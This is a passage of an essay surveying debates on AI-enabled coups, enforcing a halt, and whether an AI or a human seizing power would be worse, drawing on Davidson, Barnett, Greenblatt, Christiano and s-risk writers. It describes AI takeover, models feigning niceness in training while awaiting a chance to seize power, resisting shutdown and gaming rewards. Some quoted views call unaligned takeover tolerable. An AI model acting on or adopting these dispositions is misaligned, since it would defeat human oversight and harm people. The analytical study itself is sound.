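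### When obedient AI removes the need for people

Humans could also control powerful AI by building it and making it obey, which may be a shorter route to tyranny. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize a country by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Some soldiers may refuse to fire on crowds, and some officials may refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that did those jobs would not refuse if their developers had succeeded in making them obey the would-be dictator, so better control of AI makes this kind of takeover easier.

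Hadshar told Qureshi that the need for willing helpers currently limits how extreme anyone's project can be, and that she expects this limit to disappear. She doesn't think a small group would need a coup to take power. In one of her scenarios, Americans still vote, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. Most people have no labour to withhold, and because they are getting richer, many don't notice that they have lost anything.

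She also said that she wouldn't be very concerned about *extreme* concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level forever. Opponents of a halt tend to leave out this point in its favour. An enforced halt creates a powerful central agency, but that agency depends on human inspectors and police, who can disobey. A successful project to build obedient superintelligence might need no world police at the start, but it could free its owner from depending on anyone. If tyranny is the main worry, such a project looks considerably more dangerous to me than a successful halt.

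A human takeover may not keep AI under control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and could not easily use other humans to keep it in check. The commenter allowed that if the AI did hand power back to the plotters, that would be some evidence that alignment was working. On this view, human coups mostly reduce the chance that nobody takes over, and have much less effect on the chance of an AI takeover.

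Ordinary safety measures can also shift power. Hadshar gave the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for officials to abuse their position. Another example is auditing models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. Audits could stop a company from planting such loyalties to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from planting a way to disable its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power.

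### The price of refusing strong enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting very strong global enforcement. His 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technologies may destroy civilisation unless policing and global governance are very strong. To use invented numbers, if ten thousand people a year tried to build a weapon that could end civilisation, a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still let ten through.

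Bostrom openly described what prevention might require. In one vignette, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Computers interpret the recordings from its cameras and microphones in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. This is about as close as anyone has come to describing the tyranny that opponents of a halt fear, and it is part of his argument about how humanity could survive.

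Biological weapons are the closest real case. Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba, in another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, explain that the 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system, and that a sophisticated Soviet weapons programme continued long after the treaty opened for signature. The equipment keeps getting cheaper, and a microscopic sample of some bacteria can quickly grow into a large stock. But they also warn against controls that hold back medicine. Infectious disease was killing about 14 million people a year when they wrote, while the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States killed five. Strict limits on AI could do similar harm if they delayed new treatments.

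The journalist Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an international inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan called this best-case thinking, because the inspectorate might do much more than search freezers. His reply is fair, but it doesn't address the danger if the anthrax is real. Anyone who always rejects strong enforcement has to hope that no technology of the kind Bostrom describes ever arrives, or that people find a defence that doesn't involve watching everyone.

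Caplan and Bostrom also disagreed about whether the world can avoid central rule by declining to build it. In correspondence that Caplan reports in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. He also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought such a takeover highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough. For AI, this depends on whether a lead of about six months, MIRI's estimate for the United States over China, is enough. That lead would be a minor advantage if AI improves steadily, but possibly a decisive one if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In that case, refusing to set up a world authority by agreement could allow one country to impose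 one by force.

### Inspecting chips instead of people

Supporters of a halt can reply that an enforcement agency doesn't need general powers. Its founders could limit it by law to regulating large-scale AI training, let it inspect chips and data centres but not homes, and give its powers an expiry date. Several states could each hold some of the means to shut down AI systems, so that no single authority had all of those means.

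A narrow mandate is harder to keep than to write. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, the agency doesn't need to know what anyone says in private. If the number falls to a handful, its staff will either ask for more powers or fail at their job, and they can honestly argue that the founders would have wanted them to have those powers.

Expiry clauses have a mixed record. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, but Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was meant to last three months, became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. An AI halt seems likelier to follow the German example, since at each renewal somebody could say that alignment remained unsolved. It might help to have the surveillance powers expire before the ban and to require a large majority to renew them. If everything lapsed at once, and chips or methods had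 kept improving during the halt, developers could suddenly train much more capable systems than anyone had tested.

The most ambitious proposals would gather most advanced chips in a few monitored sites under an international agency and let member states switch them off remotely. Perhaps 30% of members could vote to stop a project. That threshold is low enough that a majority could not shield dangerous work, but high enough that one state could not shut the system down on a whim. Members could also use the switches against the agency if somebody captured it. I like this feature because it spreads the power to stop AI much more widely than the power to use it.

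But gathering the chips also creates a target well worth capturing. To protect against extreme concentrations of power, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best AI. An off-switch also works only on computers, so if the agency already had a large human police force, the agency's members could turn off every chip and still face the police.

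Having several states in charge doesn't guarantee that they will check one another either. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because none of them would make the others look bad. Hadshar worries that AI systems could enforce deals between powers forever, letting a few regimes divide the world's resources and never have to compete again. Governments that jointly held the off-switches would be well placed to make such a deal. Sharing control seems a much stronger safeguard if some of those governments are democracies whose citizens can replace the people making the deals.

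Arms control offers some evidence that inspection need not lead to world government. Nouri and Chyba report that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, can inspect more than a thousand facilities, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can verify the destruction of declared stockpiles. Neither agency has become anything close to a government.

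Nuclear inspection works largely because making a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that produce them are expensive and hard to hide. Training the largest AI models is similar today because it takes huge numbers of chips, which very few factories make. Biology has no such bottleneck, and Nouri and Chyba thought inspection would be much harder there. They considered inspection for cyberattacks absurd, because computers are so widespread that only a "remarkably invasive" regime could monitor them. The nuclear comparison therefore holds for AI as long as dangerous systems need large clusters of chips, and it weakens as training methods improve.

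The inspectorates have also stayed small partly because powerful states wanted them small. Negotiators spent ten years on an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, until the United States withdrew its support in 2001. It said the measures would not verify compliance and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Governments that guard their secrets this closely are unlikely to let an AI agency grow into a world government by accident, at least while they keep their own armies. They are also likely to resist the inspections that a reliable halt would need. MIRI's draft treaty leaves military strikes to its member states, so it would then depend on their willingness to attack.

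## The case that AI rulers might be no worse than human ones

If obedient AI could put one person in charge of the world permanently, it matters whether that person would rule any better than an AI that seized power for itself. Tom Davidson explained why he doubts this in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, published in January 2025 and revised in May. In the January version he leaned towards "preferring AI even conditional on takeover". In the revision he leans, a little more cautiously, towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

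### How humans and AI systems get their characters

Davidson first compares what shapes human and AI rulers. Evolution often favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and selfishness still benefits people often enough that they keep learning it. Societies punish bad behaviour, but nobody can watch a person all day or read their thoughts. Developers can come much closer to doing both with AI, and they also choose which behaviour to reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they liked. Davidson thinks nothing in human evolution or upbringing compares with the effort developers put into rewarding honesty, patience and kindness. The models of early 2025 already seemed to him much nicer than most people.

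He doesn't infer that AI systems won't seek power. A system that cares about human welfare may want power to promote it, and a superhuman system might find power very easy to get.

But this kind of training rewards a model for *appearing* nice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant pointed out that a capable system waiting for its chance to take over would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals were, so rewarding the behaviour would do nothing to select the goals. Another participant doubted that anyone could detect selfishness in a system much smarter than its overseers. Davidson asked why developers couldn't work up from systems at about human level, presumably by using each generation they trust to watch the next. In his note, he says only that this might work.

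Davidson makes two further points in the AI's favour. First, some humans enjoy cruelty or want revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be cruel for its own sake, and developers will try not to encourage such traits. Second, an AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely smart, so he expects it to avoid huge mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling a threat from a rival or failing to contain a technology that could destroy civilisation. Davidson considers this second point very important, but it seems less important than he suggests. He concedes that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well, though the human would still have to take the advice. Competence in a ruler is also good only if the ruler's goals are tolerable.

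### The ones who would seize power

Davidson compares only the humans and AI systems that would actually seize power, which at first seems to weaken his case. People know roughly how human characters vary but very little about what future AI systems will value, so the range of possibilities is much wider for AI. AI rulers could therefore be better than human ones on average and still be more likely to be extremely bad.

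Suppose that moral quality follows a bell curve in both humans and AI systems, where higher scores are better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that only those scoring below −1 would seize power. That includes about 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems. Those humans average about −1.5 and those AI systems about −2.8, so the group that is better on average produces the worse ruler. These scores measure character, not the value of a future, so 0 represents an average person rather than a dead Earth.

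Davidson draws a graph along these lines and then objects to it. An AI with excellent long-term goals could still have a reason to seize power, because power would help it achieve them. People and AI systems hold back mostly because of a separate disposition to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom. For an AI, this includes corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach the AI restraint, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

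To see how much difference this makes, let the same shares of each group seize power as before, but choose the least restrained members instead of the least moral. Their morals now depend on how closely morality and restraint go together. Let the correlation be 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AI systems, where 1 would mean that one trait perfectly predicts the other and 0 that they are unrelated. The average moral quality of those who seize power is then

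m − r × s × k,

where m is the whole group's average, r is the correlation and s is the spread. The last term, k, is how far the selected members' average restraint falls below that of the whole group, measured in standard deviations. It is about 1.53 for the lowest 16% of a bell curve and 1.27 for the lowest 25%. For humans this gives 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 1.53, or about −1.2. For AI systems it gives 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.27, or about −0.1.

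| | Average of the whole group | Share seizing power | Average of those who seize power, if bad morals decide | Average of those who seize power, if lack of restraint decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 16% | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| AI systems | 1 | 25% | −2.8 | −0.1 |

The AI now makes the better ruler. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but they show which assumptions matter. With the human correlation held at 0.8, the AI ruler stays ahead until the AI correlation reaches about 0.58. AI systems don't need to start out nicer than people to do about as well. If their overall average were 0, those that seized power would average about −1.1, roughly level with the humans. The argument therefore depends less on how nice AI systems are in general than on whether a disobedient one is likely to be bad in other ways too.

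There are reasons to expect a fairly high correlation among humans. Davidson pictures the likely usurper as self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). But he also suggests the correlation may be lower, because such people often mistreat others to get ahead, and someone who already rules the world amid great abundance has less need to.

For AI, the correlation could be low if obedience is unusually hard to instil. MIRI's researchers have long suspected that it is, since an AI pursuing almost any goal has some reason to resist being switched off. Teaching an AI good values might avoid that problem. But if takeover happens because developers cannot shape their systems' goals at all, the values will probably be bad too, and the correlation will be high. Davidson and one of his critics on LessWrong disagreed over the same question of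 whether alignment is easy or hard.

Making takeover rarer would also change which AI systems do it. If safety work meant that only 1% of AI systems would seize power, those systems would average about −1.4 in the second version of the example, well below −0.1. The safety work would still be a great success, because takeover would be much less likely. If only 1% of humans would seize power, they would average about −2.1.

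The way a human takes power matters too. Another LessWrong participant was most worried about AI companies with poor security, because a thief who stole a model's weights could use the model to seize power. Anyone able and willing to infiltrate a large company or the US government to do this is probably much worse than the average official. If companies keep their models secure, the people in control may be better than such thieves.

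One commenter accepted the considerations in Davidson's note but not his conclusion. They thought human takeover would probably be better on average than AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty. They recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, had often discussed the question.

### What future training might reward

Davidson's main doubt is about training that has little to do with kindness. Developers were running out of internet text, and he expected them to train future systems largely on tasks a computer can mark, such as games, software engineering and AI research. Automatic marking rewards whatever gets the task done. A system might come to care about making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. If it then took over, it might run the universe very efficiently for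 no purpose any person would value.

He still expects future systems to get some training in being helpful, harmless and honest, and he sees no reason for them to become selfish unless a faulty reward encourages it. He guesses that such an AI might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value. That training could vary with the AI's job. An AI counsellor would probably get far more training in kindness than an AI that manages freight, so it might matter which of them took over.

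This suggests that developers could train an AI software engineer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes check how it treated them, instead of training it by itself on automatically marked tasks. Davidson thinks the resulting system would be less likely to attempt a takeover and would make a better ruler if it succeeded.

*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment is hard, is more pessimistic about the same trend. It accepts that how nice Anthropic's model Claude seems is some evidence in favour of current systems, but expects future ones to be different. This is largely because it considers learning from human text safer than reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. One critic on LessWrong thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to human text and small amounts of feedback, but did not expect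 them to. Another participant replied that developers could still control a system's values by controlling its data.

### Whether its goals would make sense to us

Even if training goes wrong, Davidson doesn't expect AI systems to care about things that seem completely alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts, which humans and AI systems both learn. Developers will try to attach an AI's goals to the concepts people think are good, and he expects them to mostly succeed. An AI's values might still change as it learned more, much as human values have changed since a thousand years ago, when people might have said that only God was good, but a human ruler's values could change too.

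A critic in the thread thought the history of machine learning was evidence against this, because systems trained by reinforcement learning often pick up goals their trainers didn't intend. In one known case of unintended learning, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures. But a measuring ruler is an ordinary human concept, so the case doesn't show that the goals of AI systems will be alien. The critic accepted that unintended goals need not be alien, but said that goals would probably become harder for humans to understand as systems grew more complex, while admitting to having no strong evidence for this.

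Another participant gave a reason for caution about how far AI concepts match human ones. Researchers sometimes describe in plain language what one part of a network seems to do, then replace that part with something that follows the description. The replacement often doesn't work, which suggests that the description missed something. That could be because the network's concepts differ from human ones, but it could also be because the researchers' methods are still crude.

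However, a civilisation devoted forever to a goal that is easy to understand, such as "finish the project on time", could still be worthless. Whether people can recognise the goal may therefore not be what matters most.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that alien motives are less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares think, because nobody needs to build systems with long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue extremely hard. It grants that alien motives are a problem in systems that do pursue long-term goals extremely hard. An AI that has seized the world and means to keep it is probably such a system, so the essay gives more reason to hope that we can avoid takeover than that takeover would turn out well.

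### An unconstrained dictator

The same critic argued that an AI which took over would be much more likely than a human to cause extinction. Hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, but an AI that had departed from its makers' intentions could have almost any goal, and many goals would lead to human extinction as a side effect.

Matthew Barnett replied that nobody knows what a human with that much power would do, because no human has ever had it. Past conquerors needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while committing genocide against other groups, and Barnett thought he did so largely because he needed their cooperation. Barnett found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have effortlessly replaced anybody on Earth with something he preferred, including an AI. A dictator might be merely indifferent to most people, but an AI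 with the goal of filling the world with paperclips would also be merely indifferent.

The critic answered that most human desires beyond food and safety are about other people. A tyrant may want unconditional love or may want everyone to cower, but both desires require other people. Barnett agreed but was not reassured, because a tyrant with absolute power could satisfy such desires in horrible ways. He also expected people to find AI companions at least as satisfying as human ones. The tyrant may keep a court and have no use for anyone else.

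The two also disagreed about how bad it would be if a tyrant kept a small, powerless population alive. Barnett saw little moral difference between this and extinction. The critic thought they were extremely different because, as MIRI had argued, survivors might one day change things. A later commenter made a similar point about human takeover in general, saying that all but the very worst cases would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers. Davidson asked why, since a human who had seized power would presumably ask a superintelligence how to keep it. The commenter agreed that the AI might help the ruler become immortal, but thought a human would still be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence, and more likely to care about other people for their own sake. How much this matters depends on how long each kind of rule would last.

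Another participant thought that a human ruler's narrow interests might limit the damage. A dictator may do terrible things nearby, but few people have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe could still turn out fairly well. This assumes that the dictator lets free people settle the rest. Someone replied that a determined power-seeker would instead send out machines to stockpile all the reachable matter, to live for as long as physics allows.

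### The value of a future without humans

An AI civilisation might be worth something even if it did nothing for people. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which AI systems that don't share human aims would still be "good successors". He defined a good successor as an AI he would rather put in charge than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

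His estimate for unaligned AI in general was much lower. He guessed that what such systems did for themselves would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He was very unsure of this figure and said that more thought might move it down to 0% or above 90%.

Christiano warned against confusing an AI's welfare with its merits as a ruler. An AI system might be conscious and wrong to mistreat, but it wouldn't follow that people should be happy with whatever it chose to do. Optimists tend to compare AI systems to children, who may do strange things with the universe but are ours in some sense. Christiano thought corporations were just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space maximising profit, or some leftover version of profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. The confusion could get worse, because developers will be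 able to make AI systems that are very good at winning sympathy.

Still, he thought some unaligned AI systems would deserve to take over, mainly because of the golden rule. If humans met an alien civilisation in much the same position as their own, he would be uncomfortable with humans exploiting it, for much the same reasons that he would object to one country exploiting another. If an unaligned AI resembled such aliens closely enough, a fair-minded civilisation might hand its world over to the AI rather than run a serious risk of extinction.

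He illustrated this with a scheme he called completely insane. People simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than theirs, test whether that civilisation would treat others generously, and hand over the real world if it passes. If every civilisation did this, the generous ones would in effect trade worlds, and none would have to risk extinction. The scheme is hopelessly impractical, but it makes the claim precise. An AI built without human values could still come from a process that produces decent beings about as reliably as the one that produced us, though few people would say this of current training methods.

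Christiano treated all this as a fallback. He preferred aligned AI because it would let people keep thinking about what they want, including whether to hand over power later, before doing anything irreversible. A reader of his essay pointed out that failure could also be worse than an empty universe. If alien life exists within reach, a worthless AI that spreads through space might take up room that something valuable would have used, whereas a human civilisation destroyed by nuclear war would leave that room free.

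Barnett took a more favourable view of unaligned AI in a 2024 essay. He thinks consciousness is probably not rare, since humans and octopuses are both widely believed to have it even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If complex minds tend to become conscious, even AI systems with odd goals might feel satisfaction in achieving them. An AI that wants paperclips might enjoy getting them, just as a person enjoys getting a luxury watch, even if both desires look pointless. He also expects AI systems trained on human writing to pick up many human concepts of value, so their goals may not be very odd.

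Barnett also sees little evidence that humans in control would try to fill the universe with happy beings. Most people mainly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. Apart from having children, the most common reason people create conscious creatures is to use them, for example as meat. He expects most resources in an aligned future to go to ordinary consumption, so the number of conscious minds would depend largely on which kind of worker was cheapest. Much the same economics would apply to an unaligned future.

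Barnett therefore concludes that alignment is plausibly about neutral for someone who wants only the greatest total welfare and doesn't care who enjoys it. This claim is much stronger than saying that unaligned AI has some value, and it can fail in several ways. One reader noted that many pessimists think of intelligence simply as the power to optimise, with joy and curiosity as human extras that a powerful AI may well lack. Another strongly disagreed with Barnett about where the value in a human-run future would come from, arguing that if a small minority of humans deliberately used their share of the universe to create excellent lives, they might produce far more value than everyone else's consumption did by accident. Barnett replied that he sees little difference between human and AI consumption, whichever part of it produces the value.

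Barnett doesn't think this settles whether alignment is worth doing. It is clearly worth doing for anyone who cares about people alive now or about preserving the human species, and he gives weight to present people himself. But he doesn't think humans should always have the final say. In his *Shortform* posts, he said he would be happy to bring unaligned AI systems into the legal system and give them some control over the future, as people already do with their children. Sharing control in this way is very different from welcoming an AI that seizes all of it.

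### Two sets of numbers

In an earlier exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to put figures on the loss. Greenblatt guessed that AI systems which took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of continued human control. Barnett ranked four possibilities:

| Outcome | Value, by Barnett's estimate |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI built now | 100% |
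| Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI built now | 15% |
| Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% |

Barnett's 15% for unaligned AI now is within Greenblatt's range, so the sympathetic writer and the worried one nearly agree on how bad failure would be. Near the end, Greenblatt wondered whether they had only minor quantitative disagreements. Both called their estimates uncertain. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, and Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question. Greenblatt doubted that people whose judgement he would trust had spent even three years of full-time work on it in total.

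They reached similar figures by different reasoning. Greenblatt asked what the AI would do with the resources of the universe. He would be fairly happy for aliens to get them, an outcome he valued at 50–90% of human control, because aliens would have evolved in a position somewhat like ours. Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AI systems trained on human data. But Greenblatt considered only AI systems that had staged a coup or revolution, which he thought about 25% likely. He took a successful coup as strong evidence that the systems' makers had failed to give them good motives. He imagined a system trained first on vast amounts of poor-quality text and then selected harshly by results, so that it learned to trick its overseers and pursue reward ruthlessly.

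Barnett didn't think a takeover was strong evidence of bad motives. He said that humans deceive each other too, and suspected that what people say they would do as world dictator often differs from what they would really choose. He also found the word "takeover" vague, because one could say that politicians, as a class, have already taken over the world. He thought AI takeover was nearly inevitable and not necessarily bad if defined broadly, and bad but not very likely if defined narrowly.

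His low value for unaligned AI seems to come more from what would happen to people now alive. He said he cares less about humanity as a species than about existing people, their relationships and communities, and something like their present values. Much of that will be gone in 100 years, which is why he values even perfectly aligned AI half as much if it comes that late. He didn't explain why he rates unaligned AI higher if it comes in a century than if it comes now, but presumably today's people would have lived out their lives by then.

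Barnett and Greenblatt disagree mainly about delay. On Barnett's figures, waiting a century for AI certain to be aligned would be better than building it now only if AI built now had more than about a 59% chance of being unaligned. If the harm from waiting built up evenly, each year of delay would have to reduce that chance by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Greenblatt would keep waiting for a much smaller reduction, somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 points a year. In a later essay, Barnett says he expects advanced AI to make people much richer and perhaps much longer-lived, so he thinks delay probably harms people alive now unless the risk of extinction or something equally bad is at least one in three. He cites models by the economist Chad Jones in which people accept a risk of about that size, though only under some assumptions. If extra wealth quickly stops making people better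 off, they become far more cautious, unless AI also greatly reduces deaths from other causes.

None of these figures is for a human dictator. Greenblatt was comparing AI takeover with a future in which people think carefully, perhaps for a very long time, before deciding which beings should inherit the universe. He said he trusted the present power structures of Western countries and AI companies more than the motives AI training was likely to produce. Someone who seizes the world might never reflect or listen to others, and their rule would then lack much of what Greenblatt values in human control. If that rule were worth less than 10% of the future Greenblatt had in mind, an AI takeover would be no worse, even at the bottom of his range.

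## The case from suffering: futures worse than extinction

Barnett, Greenblatt and Christiano all gave unaligned AI a value above zero, so on their figures the worst a ruler could do was waste the future. If some futures are worse than extinction, and so have a value below zero, a different AI looks most dangerous. An AI indifferent to minds may leave the universe empty, but an AI under firm human control does what its controllers want, and people have sometimes wanted others to suffer.

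*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor start from the familiar idea that some fates are worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most respondents said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would each be worse than death. Those were predictions, but some people in very bad conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor think a whole civilisation could also suffer a fate worse than death.

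Space settlement could greatly increase the number of minds that might suffer. By one published estimate, a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and humanity might eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their total suffering would far exceed that of all the victims of cruelty and nature in Earth's history.

### How much misery makes a future worse than nothing

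Suppose a happy life counts as +1, a miserable life as −1 and never existing as 0. A future is then worse than an empty one only if miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all time. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, might accept a future with trillions of miserable lives if it also had many more happy ones.

Other people give suffering extra weight. If it takes k happy lives to make up for one miserable life, a future is worse than nothing when the share of miserable lives exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1, about 9% when it is 10 and about 1% when it is 100. Someone who sets k at 1 can think almost any human-run future is better than extinction, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for torture would struggle to describe a large civilisation that is better than extinction.

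Sotala and Gloor give several reasons for a high k. Some people think it matters more to help those who are worst off. Others think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create new happy people, so an empty universe is no great loss while a miserable one is terrible. Epicurean and Buddhist traditions treat happiness as the absence of suffering, so creating more of it would have no value in itself. All of these views have opponents, whose intuitions Sotala and Gloor say they did not survey. They also quote Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably difficult to build an acceptable theory on the idea that creating people is neutral.

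### Cruel rulers with obedient AI

The most direct cause of mass suffering would be a ruler who enjoys it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who combine sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain, with some of the dark traits that Davidson expects in a usurper. Its main examples are Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims; Mao, who enjoyed watching torture; and Hitler, who had men who had plotted against him filmed as they were slowly hanged. Such people may be overrepresented among leaders, because some of the same traits make people crave power and help them get it. The most dangerous ones are hard to spot because they control their impulses and pose as selfless.

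Althaus and Baumann ask us to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that did what he wanted and a way to copy his mind onto a computer, which might let him live forever. The real dictators grew old and depended on other people, but nobody would be left to restrain this one. This future requires alignment to succeed, at least in the sense that the AI obeys its owner. Davidson, too, thought a human ruler more likely than an AI to be sadistic.

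The victims could include minds that don't exist yet. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a future society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or fill enormous game worlds with conscious characters for players to hurt. A player in an ordinary computer game may kill thousands of opponents, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

Spreading power widely wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Sotala and Gloor think that if the first superintelligence gave everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happened there, some people would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. This arrangement would protect humans from a single tyrant, but it wouldn't protect minds living on somebody else's planet from that planet's owner.

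Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the historical evidence for the danger of malevolent rulers is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They counter that autocrats such as Atatürk and Gorbachev also came to power in harsh systems but behaved much better.

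Most sadists who enjoy the death of an enemy would also presumably not want to fill galaxies with misery. Cruelty on that scale seems more likely from a ruler who thinks that justice requires it. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, gives the example of religious believers who have thought for centuries that eternal torture is a just punishment for unbelief. He expects such beliefs to decline in the long run, but a ruler who came to power before then could make them permanent.

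Malevolent people also make AI takeover more likely. Althaus and Baumann expect them to take more risks, so a malevolent person running an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs. Keeping such people away from powerful AI is therefore a good idea whichever outcome one fears more.

### Almost the right values

An AI could also cause enormous suffering that nobody wanted if developers gave it values that were nearly right. Tomasik calls this a "near miss". If nobody could correct such an AI, people would have lost control of it, but the danger would exist only because they had tried to give it human values. The risk of a near miss is therefore a reason against attempting this kind of control, even if success would be good.

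Suppose that one AI takes over and wants only paperclips. Another takes over after its developers tried to make it fill the universe with happy beings. It correctly values the existence of conscious beings but has the wrong idea of what makes their lives go well. Perhaps it learned to recognise happiness from people saying they were happy, and so it builds minds that constantly report joy while enduring something like severe depression. A third AI understands welfare perfectly, but an error has reversed its goal, so it makes welfare as low as possible. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

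| What the AI pursues | Conscious minds | Average welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy minds, with the right idea of happiness | 1,000,000 | +1 | +1,000,000 |
| Happy minds, with the wrong idea of happiness | 1,000,000 | −0.2 | −200,000 |
| The lowest possible welfare, through a reversed sign | 1,000,000 | −1 | −1,000,000 |
| Paperclips, using some workers that suffer | 1,000 | −1 | −1,000 |

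The second AI shares far more of our values than the paperclip maker does, yet the future it creates is 200 times as bad. In the third case, if developers described human welfare more precisely, the outcome would be worse, because the AI could minimise that welfare more effectively.

Tomasik hopes that a reversed sign is unrealistic, and engineers could guard against it with repeated checks, but people do make such slips. In 2016 an IT staffer on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied that a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta, was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and the attackers got into the account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. In present AI systems, a wrong idea of happiness seems a more plausible error than a reversed sign, because nobody writes the systems' goals as a formula with a sign to reverse.

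If near misses are the only concern, more alignment research could make things better or worse. With no research, AI systems end up with goals like making paperclips, and the risk of a near miss is about zero. With perfect research, the risk is also zero. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

This problem is especially awkward for people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that a civilisation could create if it tried. An AI that cares about suffering can at best remove that millionth, but with its goal reversed it would create all the rest. By this crude calculation, making an AI care about suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik doesn't fully trust the calculation. He suspects that wider concern about suffering in society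 is good, but is less sure about trying to specify that concern in an AI.

He also isn't convinced that near misses are worse overall than other kinds of AI. An AI with mostly human values might avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maker would simulate people in unbearable pain if that was useful. In the example above, the paperclip future is worse if it contains more than 200,000 suffering workers, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many it would contain.

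An AI could also go wrong by copying human values too faithfully. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its morals from such a society might rank propriety above relieving pain. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* similarly argues that AI aligned with today's values could make today's moral blind spots permanent. One of the largest may concern AI systems themselves.

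### Digital minds as property

MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, reports estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050. If it does, and the law treats it as software, its owners will be able to copy, rent out and delete it as they like. This could cause suffering even if none of them were cruel. Robert Long, the founder of Eleos AI, told 80,000 Hours that people are bad at caring about minds unlike their own, especially when there is "a lot of money to be made by not caring".

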